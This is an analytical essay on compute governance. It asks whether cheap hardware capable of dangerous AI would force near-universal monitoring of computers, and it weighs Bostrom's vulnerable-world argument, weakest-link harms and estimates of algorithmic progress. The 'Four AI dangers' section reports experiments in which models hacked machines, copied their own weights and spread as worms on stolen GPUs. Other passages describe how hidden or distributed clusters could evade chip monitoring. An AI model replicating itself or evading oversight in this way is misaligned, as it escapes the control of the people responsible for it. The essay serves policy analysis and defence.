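# Why cheap dangerous capability would require near-total coverage of computing devices

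## The argument for watching almost every computer

Compute governance is the attempt to control artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. Its supporters mostly want to watch large data centers, because building the most capable AI systems requires one. Some writers on AI risk expect that to change. They reason that if an ordinary computer could one day train or run an AI able to cause a catastrophe, one unwatched machine might be enough to cause it, so oversight would achieve little unless it covered nearly every computer in the world. The best-known statement of this reasoning is about nuclear weapons and hardly mentions computers.

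### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if atomic bombs had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the thought experiment, Szilard instead discovers that someone can make a bomb by putting together a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right way.

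Szilard first tries to keep the discovery secret. To persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. If he doesn't explain, they have little reason to listen. A government ban on nuclear physics also fails, because students shut out of the field guess at the reason until some of them work it out, and physicists abroad make the discovery themselves.

Banning the materials wouldn't prevent people from building the bomb, because everybody already has them. No civilization can give up metal. A state could outlaw glassmaking and confiscate every window pane, but pieces of glass would still lie about the landscape for a long time. It could seize batteries, but some people would hide theirs first. Each measure might remove most of the supply, but a bomb-maker needs only one of each item. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, the authorities fall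 back on paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring after many cities have been destroyed.

He calls this predicament a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and easy to use that a small number of people will almost certainly devastate civilization with it unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in world GDP lasting over a decade. He calls the way the world is now governed the "semi-anarchic default condition," in which states cannot reliably stop every small group from acting, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely.

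The most extreme motives belong to what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the actors who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. They might act out of hatred, revenge, delusion, or a wish to see what happens. Punishment does not deter them, so catching every one of them afterwards would not help. The group does not have to be large. Bostrom suggests that halving it might lower the expected risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%, because nobody can say in advance whether a new technology would need one such person or several hundred to devastate civilization.

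### Chips, training and inference

In the AI version of the story, computer chips take the place of the glass and batteries. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, explains in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) that a GPU performs many calculations at the same time, unlike a traditional processor, so it handles the data that AI needs much faster. Gaming computers contain GPUs, and data centers hold thousands of more expensive ones, such as Nvidia's H100. In policy writing, "AI chip" usually means the data center kind.

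The chips are used for training and inference. Training creates an AI model or changes an existing one by processing huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a question. Engineers measure the computation used for both in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps.

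Training a leading AI model takes far more hardware than running it. In *The Closing Window* (2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Peter Barnett estimates that training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a single cluster of only a few GPUs can run it. AI companies use most of their chips for inference because they serve millions of users at once. The finished model is also a file that can be copied. The weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, take up around one terabyte. Someone with very little hardware may therefore be able to use a capability that took a vast data center to create.

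Algorithmic progress also reduces the computation needed for a given AI capability each year, as researchers find better model designs and training methods. Estimates of the pace differ widely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks this progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through hardware. It also describes some shortcuts that existing rules miss, such as fine-tuning, a further round of training on a finished model that typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training.

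### Why oversight stops at large clusters

Most proposals rely on the fact that training still takes many chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are a good target for regulation. First, inspectors can detect large clusters, since one with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Second, whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Third, regulators can count chips and measure their performance. Fourth, very few companies make advanced chips. Algorithms and trained models are much harder to control, because once they are public anyone can copy them at almost no cost.

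The same authors advise regulators to leave consumer computers alone, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid concentrating power. That would exempt nearly everything, since they estimate that data-center AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022.

Governments and researchers have followed this pattern. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a far stricter plan. It would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP worldwide and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost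 about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The plan is meant to halt the development of superintelligent AI, for decades if necessary, but even it would leave gaming computers unmonitored.

That makes sense as long as dangerous AI requires thousands of chips. The argument for watching almost every computer is about what happens if dangerous AI comes to require fewer.

### Five premises and a conclusion

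Coverage, in what follows, means the share of machines capable of the dangerous use that somebody monitors or technically prevents from it. Writers who appeal to the argument seldom spell out every step, but it needs five premises:

1. Small hardware will suffice. At some point an ordinary computer will be able to train or run an AI capable of causing a catastrophe.
2. One use can be catastrophic.
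3. Someone will attempt it.
4. Whoever attempts it can find an unwatched machine.
5. Nothing else will stop them.

By this argument, preventing the catastrophe requires monitoring so many computers that at most a handful in every hundred thousand are left out.

Each premise needs to be tested separately because evidence for one is mostly useless for the others. The first is a forecast about engineering, and it covers two cases, running a dangerous model or training one. Cheap computers may be able to run a dangerous model long before they can train one from scratch. In the meantime, the danger depends on someone with a large cluster training the model and letting it out, and governments can still watch large clusters.

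The second premise concerns how much harm a single success does, and easy nukes do not strictly satisfy it. One bomb destroys one city, and Bostrom reaches the devastation of civilization by supposing that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one. Stopping nine attempts in ten would save many cities in that world, but it would save nobody if any one of the remaining attempts could kill everyone.

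The third premise may require less malice in the AI version of the argument than in the nuclear one. Peter Barnett points out that people would have strong incentives to develop a highly capable model despite the risks, and that they would probably disagree about how large the risks were. Somebody could then cause a disaster while believing the system to be safe. The people who might cause a disaster would therefore include many more than the apocalyptic residual. But the fifth premise is weaker for most of these additional people, since people who don't want to destroy anything will often respond to laws, penalties and persuasion.

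Percentages are misleading when it comes to the fourth premise. Scher and colleagues observe that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their proportion of the total. They are writing about data-center chips, but the point is stronger when one computer is enough to cause harm. If there were one billion capable computers, to use an invented figure, 99.9% coverage would leave a million unmonitored. However, an unmonitored computer is of no use to an attacker who cannot tell which computers are unmonitored, or who lacks the model or the skill to use it.

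The fifth premise is the most sweeping, and the thought experiment supports it least. Bostrom argues that censorship fails because others rediscover the secret, control of materials fails when the materials are everywhere, and deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual. But he claims only that none of these is a *general* solution that would work against any dangerous invention. He accepts that targeted measures give partial protection against particular ones. For engineered diseases, he suggests background checks on laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored firms supply synthetic DNA, so that people do not own the machines that make it. If an AI on someone's laptop designed a pathogen, that person would still need to obtain the DNA. Establishing the fifth premise for a specific AI danger would therefore require showing that barriers of this kind also fail.

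Since the conclusion needs all five premises, modest doubts about each add up. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That would be alarming enough to act on, but it would not show that partial oversight is worthless.

### What its users concluded

Bostrom concludes that civilization would need real-time surveillance everywhere to have a general ability to survive inventions like easy nukes, and that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention arrives. He has in mind monitoring people, whereas the AI version of the argument calls for monitoring computers. The paper should not be read as a recommendation. Bostrom leaves open whether any such invention lies ahead, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident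 that none does. He also says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance, which he grants a full judgment would have to include.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett of MIRI) used this reasoning to argue against an indefinite pause on AI. As chips and algorithms improve, he argued, training an advanced AI will become very cheap, and people will be able to copy the result and perhaps run it on consumer devices. Enforcing a pause for more than a few decades would then plausibly require a global police state, though he called this inference uncertain. He accepted that an AI catastrophe could be worse than a police state, but he did not think the case for expecting a catastrophe was strong enough to justify creating a police state.

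Scher and colleagues start from the same trend and defend a long halt. They use an estimate that the size of cluster inspectors must watch shrinks by a factor of three each year. Eventually, widespread consumer computers become dangerous and watching data centers is no longer enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider it morally undesirable even if someone could. So they propose restricting research into more capable and more efficient AI, to stop the trend and keep the first premise false. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so inspectors would track those researchers instead of everyone's computer. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

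Peter Barnett, who co-wrote that proposal with three others, argues that governing AI through hardware probably becomes infeasible once home computers can support dangerous AI. He concludes that governments that want the option of restraining AI later must act soon to protect it, while most AI chip capacity still sits in relatively few large data centers. He does not suggest extending the monitoring to home computers.

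Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge this erosion. Each year, they write, training a model to a given level of performance takes less computing, at a lower price, and becomes "somewhat less governable". They expect a small number of well-equipped developers to have the most capable models for as long as larger training runs keep producing better ones, and regulators can reach those developers through their chips. For dangerous models too small to be regulated this way, they recommend other kinds of policy, in effect betting that the fifth premise is false.

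## How to tell whether one unwatched machine is enough

The second premise, that one use can be catastrophic, is a claim about how total harm depends on the number of successes. A success is a completed act, such as a destroyed city or an epidemic under way, so failed attempts and machines that could have done it don't count. Comparing the harm from one success with the harm from a hundred tests the premise for a particular danger. If the first success already causes the whole catastrophe, this is a weakest-link danger, and a single unwatched machine may be enough. If harm grows with the number of successes and the world can survive a few, it is a cumulative danger, and oversight that misses some machines can still prevent most of the harm.

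### The lowest dike

The distinction comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit a whole community no matter who pays for them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of such a good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anybody contributes, and under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest. The best-shot rule applies when one prize matters far more than anything else and anyone might win it, as when several laboratories look for a cure and only one has to find it.

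*Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, by the economist Michael Brooks, retells and criticizes Hirshleifer's main example, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. If the sea rises above the lowest dike, it floods the whole island, however high the other dikes are. In the argument for near-total coverage, each capable computer corresponds to a stretch of that coast.

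Attackers face the opposite rule, because they need only one success. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a contest between defenders who follow the weakest-link rule and attackers who follow the best-shot rule. When all the players value winning equally, only one attacker is active in the stable outcome, and the others rely on that one. Real attackers may not know of each other, in which case each additional attacker adds another chance of success.

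Hirshleifer argued that people have less reason to shirk under the weakest-link rule than under the summation rule, because anyone who neglects a dike gets flooded too. He thought this helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. This offers little reassurance about computers, because the apocalyptic residual wants a disaster, and someone who wrongly believes that their AI is safe doesn't know that they are putting themselves in danger.

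Brooks objects that an islander can build a dike around all of their own land. He imagines a square island that two people divide down the middle. Each has a coastline twice as long as one side of the square, and a wall along the shared boundary adds one more length. So for 50% more in building costs, an owner is safe whatever the neighbor does. If the neighbor's dike fails, only the neighbor's half floods. It is worth looking for similar barriers, such as a quarantine or a computer network that its owner has cut off from the internet, before accepting that one failure anywhere is fatal.

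### How easy and how destructive

Bostrom grades his nuclear thought experiment by difficulty. In "very easy nukes," anyone can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which would devastate civilization, one city at a time. In "moderately easy nukes," five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. Well-funded terrorists would become a much greater threat, but most cities might well survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would amount to a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom," a similar team also works for a year but produces a germ that kills billions after a release in a single place. He expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years.

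The more destructive a successful attack would be, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilization. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people today.

| Deaths per success | Successes needed to kill 1.2 billion people |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everyone | 1 |

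Bostrom treats these five levels of destructiveness as roughly equally likely, given an invention that lets an average person kill at least a million people. He also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people. Suppose there are exactly 8,000, and each would succeed once if nobody intervened. Stopping 99% of them would leave 80 successes, which is too few to devastate civilization in the first two rows but more than enough in the other three.

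Only the last row is strictly a weakest-link danger, though the row above it comes close. Every row of the table falls under Bostrom's Type-1 category, so showing that an AI danger is Type-1 doesn't show that one unwatched machine is enough.

For "worse global warming", he imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of three. No single emitter causes the disaster. It builds up slowly from many small contributions, so the authorities can punish polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if they miss a few.

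The same act can also be a weakest-link danger in one setting and harmless in another. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) discusses "recipes for ruin," simple, easily executed procedures that could end humanity or come close to it. Nielsen imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where fires are rare because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But an intense spark and a little oxygen would ignite the sand, and the burning magnesium would break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, feeding the fire until it had consumed everything in its path. The same spark on a beach on Earth would go out. Nielsen once thought that physics and existing technology determined whether such recipes exist. He changed his mind partly because of pandemics, since whether a germ can start one depends on how well people's immune systems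 already cope with it. Defenders can sometimes change such conditions, for example by vaccinating people.

### Four AI dangers

AI dangers differ widely, and it helps to classify them by asking whether the harm grows with the number of copies running, which physical steps remain, and whether defenders with far more computation can respond.

An AI that can sustain and spread itself looks most like the flood on Anarchia. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues gave an open model one prompt on one machine. It broke into a second machine, copied its own weights there and started the copy, which did the same to a third. The chain spread across three continents before the researchers ended the test after three hops. They point out that nobody can contain such an agent at a single point, because every copy has to be disabled. In *AI Agents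 Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that runs its AI model on stolen GPUs and uses them to direct its copies on weaker devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models may be months away from being able to spread without GPUs, across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes.

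One release might therefore be enough to start an outbreak, but the harm would still depend on how many copies are running and what they can do. Zhou and Freeman think that a replicator on household devices might take days to double its numbers. If it took three days, for example, one copy would need two months to become a million. Defenders could use that time to delete copies and repair the flaws that let them in. An outbreak dies out if each copy, on average, sets up fewer than one lasting successor before somebody removes it, and defenders might achieve that while missing a large share of the copies. But if copies spread faster than defenders can remove them, even one release can grow into a large outbreak. This is a greater worry with GPU servers. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per replication, and they cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. However,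 they think the small number of internet servers with suitable GPUs limits the spread for now.

These experiments are good evidence that models can copy themselves, but people often describe the results as if a disaster had already happened. Air and colleagues chose targets with one easy flaw and no defenses, and told the model where to find them. Guan and colleagues planted known weaknesses in their test network. Anthropic removed some security steps from its tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The defenses missing from these tests may not stop models for long. But copying alone doesn't kill anyone, and a million copies on television boxes could be a nuisance or a calamity depending on what they could do from there. Most of the ways they could kill people involve one of the other dangers.

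For a biological weapon, the number of copies of the AI hardly matters, since a single conversation might supply all the help it can give. Most of the work is physical. Somebody has to get hold of the DNA or a sample, grow the organism, keep it alive and release it, and at each step they can fail or attract attention. If they succeed, the danger depends on the germ. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so an attack harms only the people it reaches, and the total harm grows with the number of attacks. If a germ is contagious and deadly enough, a single release could cause a global catastrophe.

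Extra computation would give defenders only limited help against such a germ. It could speed up the design of a vaccine, but defenders would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people while the epidemic spread. So this danger can have the weakest-link form even though one unwatched computer is not enough to cause it. As AI makes fewer of the physical steps depend on human skill, the world gets closer to the point where five semi-skilled people could cause such an epidemic with a year's work.

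The harm from automated cyberattacks is mostly cumulative. Guan and colleagues note that in 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, disrupting Britain's health service, and that NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage later that year. Civilization survived both attacks. An attacker running more copies can hit more targets at once, so someone with a single machine can do only limited damage unless they steal others.

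Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix flaws, and they may get the best models first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model that the Council on Foreign Relations describes as capable of finding more than ten thousand flaws in supposedly secure networks. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and patch weaknesses. They also suggest isolating networks from one another, which is Brooks's inner wall.

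They also give reasons to doubt that this will be enough. Fixing one flaw could stop WannaCry, but it won't stop a worm that works out a new attack for each machine, and their own worm exploited flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Cyberattacks could come close to the weakest-link form where many essential services depend on the same software. A single attack that cut off electricity in several countries for months would be far worse than several hundred thousand locked computers. But showing that this is possible would require explaining why engineers could not restart the equipment by hand or replace it.

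An AI that does AI research follows the best-shot rule. Anthropic's Jack Clark, in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), argues that AI systems could soon be capable of designing, building and training more capable successors on their own. In principle, this could let one machine produce anything, but a machine with only a few chips would probably be slow. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic expects the pace of fully self-improving AI to depend almost entirely on available computation. If progress were strictly proportional to computation, a project with ten chips would need 27 years to do what a company with 100,000 chips did in a day. The actual gap would be smaller, since a clever idea may need only small experiments and the project could build on whatever the company published, but large developers would still normally reach a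 given capability first.

A worldwide halt on large developers, as Scher and colleagues propose, would change this. The strongest attempt might then come from a hidden project that kept going, and it would have years to catch up with systems that were no longer improving. The people most worried about small unwatched machines often want such a halt, and their position is consistent, because a halt would make those machines matter more. The research also produces information that people can copy. If someone used a few chips to find a method that made training much cheaper, and then published it, every other unwatched machine would become more dangerous. Turning the research into a new model requires no physical step, but the model would still need a way to do harm, either by one of the routes above or by one that nobody has thought of.

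Because these answers differ so much, it is a mistake to treat all AI dangers alike. Anyone who generalizes from a biological catastrophe will conclude that incomplete oversight of cyberattacks is useless. Generalizing from ransomware leads to the conclusion that a few misses never matter, which could be fatal if the next danger is a contagious germ.

### One small machine against larger defenders

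The hardest case is an unwatched machine running a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human expert. Some people think a single such machine would be decisive. Others reply that a little computation has little effect when the defenders have much more of it.

Nielsen's notes offer some of the best support for the first view, although they are about dangerous inventions in general. Great destruction doesn't have to be expensive. He calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton nuclear explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. It isn't very reassuring that nobody has stumbled on a cheap way to cause such destruction so far, because accidental discovery covers only a tiny fraction of what is possible. An adversary who understands the subject can search for the dangerous part directly. A superintelligent AI might be that adversary, and it would need to find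 only one attack that nobody was ready for. It also would not have to stay on one machine. Guan and colleagues' worm started with one GPU and took over others as it spread.

The reply is that the defenders would have the same software. If a home computer could run a superintelligent AI, a large data center could run tens of thousands of copies of it, or a better one. The defenders' copies could also look for recipes for ruin, and would probably find them first. The AI on the home computer would have to recruit people, order equipment or break into systems that stronger AIs were guarding.

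This reply assumes that the owners of the large computers will use them for defense, can trust the AI that runs on them, and can turn what it finds into protection quickly enough. Tens of thousands of copies of the AI might discover a software flaw within a minute, but every hospital still has to install the fix, and an attacker can target whichever one is slowest. Under a worldwide halt, the defenders might not be allowed to run an AI as capable as the attacker's.

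The first view depends on the even larger assumption that some attack needs very few resources and that even a much greater effort could neither foresee nor blunt it. Nobody has shown this for any AI danger. Nielsen, who takes the possibility of recipes for ruin seriously, considers it an open question whether they exist and believes that disagreement about this underlies many disputes over existential risk. The defenders' advantage probably matters most in software, where the remedy is more software, and least against a contagious germ, where the response is limited by how fast factories and clinics can work. On present evidence, it is reasonable to worry that one machine is enough in biology, but there is little support for treating this as a general rule.

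Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could have a model attack a realistic network while the same model defends it with 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as much computation. If the damage falls steeply as the defenders get more computation, a lone machine is a minor threat to networks like that one. If it barely falls, even having most of the world's chips won't protect the defenders. Researchers could also repeat the replication tests while people hunt for the copies, to measure how many surviving copies each one produces. In biology, it would help to know how long the physical steps take attackers and defenders when both have the best AI assistance.

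It also matters how long dangerous capabilities stay with large developers before they reach home computers. If the delay is two years and a typical repair takes six months, defenders have time to spare, provided they use it. A patch for the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited was available for months before either worm struck.

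## How to estimate the smallest machine that must be watched

The first premise, that small hardware will one day be enough, can be tested with simple arithmetic. The amount of computation a dangerous AI takes determines how many chips it requires, and therefore how small a machine inspectors would have to watch. Nobody knows that amount, so the estimate is a wide range, and it differs greatly between training an AI and running one.

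### From operations to chips

Scher and colleagues want to stop all training above 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors cannot see how many operations a hidden computer has performed, but they can look for the computer. The authors therefore convert their limit on computation into a limit on chips:

chips needed = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds available)

They assume that the chips use FP8, a number format less precise than the common 16-bit one but twice as fast. An H100 can then perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. They also assume 50% utilization, which they call "realistic but optimistic," because chips spend some of their time waiting for data. That leaves about 10^15 useful operations per second per chip.

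| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When inspectors would have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The last column is the authors' own schedule, counted from the day the agreement takes effect. They think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Satellites can spot the power lines and waste heat of a huge data center, but inspectors would need sales records, informants and sting operations to find a small cluster.

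This is one reason why they set the limit at 16. A lower limit would be even harder to enforce and would affect more ordinary people. Very few individuals own 16 H100s, and a few old gaming consoles would not exceed the limit. Sixteen chips are also too slow to be much use for forbidden training. A hidden cluster of that size could reach 10^22 FLOP in a week, but they consider models of that scale harmless so far. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take two years, which they call "somewhat impractical."

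The limit therefore depends on two guesses, that AI trained with less than 10^24 FLOP is not dangerous and that hardly anyone would wait two years. The paper says nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities. It gives two reasons for choosing 10^24 FLOP: AI trained with less is unlikely to be dangerous with current algorithms, and the threshold leaves some room for algorithms to improve. That is slightly below what developers had used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. The paper also says the limit on chips may have to drop, perhaps to eight.

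### How fast the limit shrinks

Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that pace, a limit of 16 H100s drops to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and 0.6 of an H100 after three. Soon after that, it reaches gaming computers.

The pace may be much faster. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today (an invented figure), the compute required has to fall 10,000-fold before 16 H100s can train it in a week. This takes log(10,000) ÷ log(yearly improvement factor) years.

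| Yearly improvement | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2 | 4 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The middle column is the one to worry about if somebody with 16 chips is willing to let them run for two years.

Computation also gets cheaper. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the amount a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 each year for six decades. If that continued for another 8.4 years, computing power that costs $500,000 today would cost about $17,000. Many more people could then afford a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, so even a limit that stayed at 16 would become harder to enforce.

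### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimate of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and not the later stages that teach it to follow instructions or reason through problems. Those later stages have become much more important since then.

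The estimate of 60 comes from Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the proposed agreement. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and picked out those that reached a given benchmark score with less training computation than any earlier model. For each score, a line fitted through these models gives the rate at which the requirement fell. The rates range from a factor of two per year at one score to a factor of 30,000 at another. Their median is 16 and a weighted average is about 60, so the headline number depends on the averaging method. Scher's own best guess is 20, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200.

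Some of these lines run through only two or three models, which can produce absurd results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) warns about one such case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. Taken literally, a fivefold improvement in a month implies a 5^12-fold improvement in a year, or about 244 million times.

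Scher was also measuring something different, which he calls catch-up. This is how soon others can reach a capability with less training computation once one developer has reached it. Followers have an advantage, since they know the capability is possible and can often learn from the leader's model. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training computation. Critics replied that newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and that models that reason at length make up for less training by doing more computation when they run.

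Catch-up is still the right measure here, because the argument is about how soon someone with little hardware could repeat what a large developer has done. But distillation requires an existing, stronger model to learn from, so rates that include it are of little use for estimating how soon a small group could reach a dangerous capability first.

Ho has since raised the estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho guesses that the computation needed falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 50, but admits that this guess could easily change. In the invented example, that range gives 2.4 to 13 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

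All these rates may be too high for small machines. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main inventions of 2012 to 2023. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over that period. At small scales, the researchers could account for a gain of less than 100 times, or about 1.5 times a year. Much of the rest seems to come from inventions that help more as training gets larger. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

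If recent inventions work the same way, they will save far more compute for a company with a vast cluster than for a hobbyist. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates progress at 1.6 times a year when training data and model size stay the same. At that rate, the fall from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP would take almost 20 years.

That is probably too slow. The largest of these experiments used 10^18 FLOP, which is 10,000 times less than 16 H100s can do in a week. The experiments also did not test improvements in training data, which Ho suspects account for most of the progress. Four years is a middle guess for the example, but two or fifteen would not be surprising.

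Any such extrapolation also assumes that progress is steady. The transformer alone equaled about two years of average progress, and Scher and colleagues worry that a similar jump could come with little warning. Progress could also speed up if AI takes over the research. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) calls this a "slipstream effect," because building ever larger models would then make small dangerous ones easier to build.

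Progress could also stall. Nobody has shown that the compute needed to train every capability can fall by a factor of 10,000, and it may fall more slowly for the skills needed for a catastrophe than for benchmark scores. A small group would still need to obtain the new methods and the data. The estimate depends on the starting point as much as the rate. If the capability really takes 10^27 FLOP today, the estimated time grows by one year with a tenfold fall in compute each year, and by two years with a threefold fall.

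### Running a model takes far less

Training takes a lot of computation because the chips must process trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, they calculate the model's prediction, compare it with the real text and work out how to adjust every weight. As a rule of thumb, this takes six operations per weight. Generating a token with the finished model takes only two, because the weights aren't adjusted, and an answer may be only a thousand tokens long.

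Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would keep 16 H100s busy for 18 years. Writing a thousand-token answer with that model would take 2 × 10^14 FLOP, less than one H100 can do in a second. In practice the answer would take longer because the chip has to keep fetching weights from memory, but it would still take far less time than training.

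Running a model mainly requires enough memory to hold it. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 1,280 gigabytes outside monitored facilities, which is the memory of sixteen H100s. The top open models take up around 1,000 gigabytes, so the plan would leave people free to run them on unwatched machines. Scher and colleagues accept this because they do not think today's models are catastrophically dangerous, and because nobody can recall weights that are already public.

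If somebody trained a dangerous model and released it, inspectors would immediately need to watch any machine that could hold the model, rather than only clusters of thousands of chips, even without further algorithmic progress. Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring, and that it might then be effectively impossible to stop people from using it.

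Even an unreleased model would be a problem. Developers normally make many copies of a model during training, on different chips and in saved checkpoints. Barnett points out that a developer who deleted them all might have no way to prove it to other governments. Both proposals therefore concentrate on preventing the training.

A released model may also be easy to make more dangerous. Scher and colleagues propose banning further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that existed before the agreement, but a hidden cluster of 16 H100s could reach that limit in 73 days.

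Small machines may be less dangerous than they look, because some models become more capable when they run for longer, working through a problem step by step or trying many solutions. If a capability becomes dangerous only with a great deal of such work, an attacker may still need a large cluster, which inspectors may already be watching. This would help more against automated cyberattacks than against biological weapons, for which one conversation with a model might be enough.

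### Many small clusters

The formula for converting operations into chips applies to a single cluster, but a group could combine several. In distributed training, separate sites work on the same model and share their results over a network. A cluster of 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, but a hundred such clusters could together do it in a week if they lost no time to communication.

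Splitting the work across several sites would lose some efficiency, because chips in a data center constantly exchange data over links much faster than ordinary internet connections. But researchers are finding ways for the sites to communicate less, and Barnett notes that both leading AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish such methods.

To try to close this gap, Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they work together on a task, even in different buildings, or if the connection between them is faster than 25 gigabits per second. The cap on memory is also meant to hinder distributed training, since a large model is hard to train at sites without enough memory to hold it. If that is not enough, Barnett suggests lowering the caps, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or assigning the search to intelligence agencies. He warns that a competent adversary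 might disguise the traffic.

Distributed training makes large numbers of unwatched computers a concern, though it does little to make any one of them dangerous. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s each would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, and their owner would have to house and power them without anyone noticing. A state or a rich company could do this much more easily than a lone member of the apocalyptic residual. But if algorithmic progress cut the computation needed by a factor of 100, one of those clusters would be enough.

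### What small models can already do

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, used a public leaderboard to study more than 5,000 open language models. Each had an average score on six benchmarks covering skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. Puri took all the models that had beaten a given score by each date and recorded their 25th-percentile size, meaning that a quarter of them were that size or smaller. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

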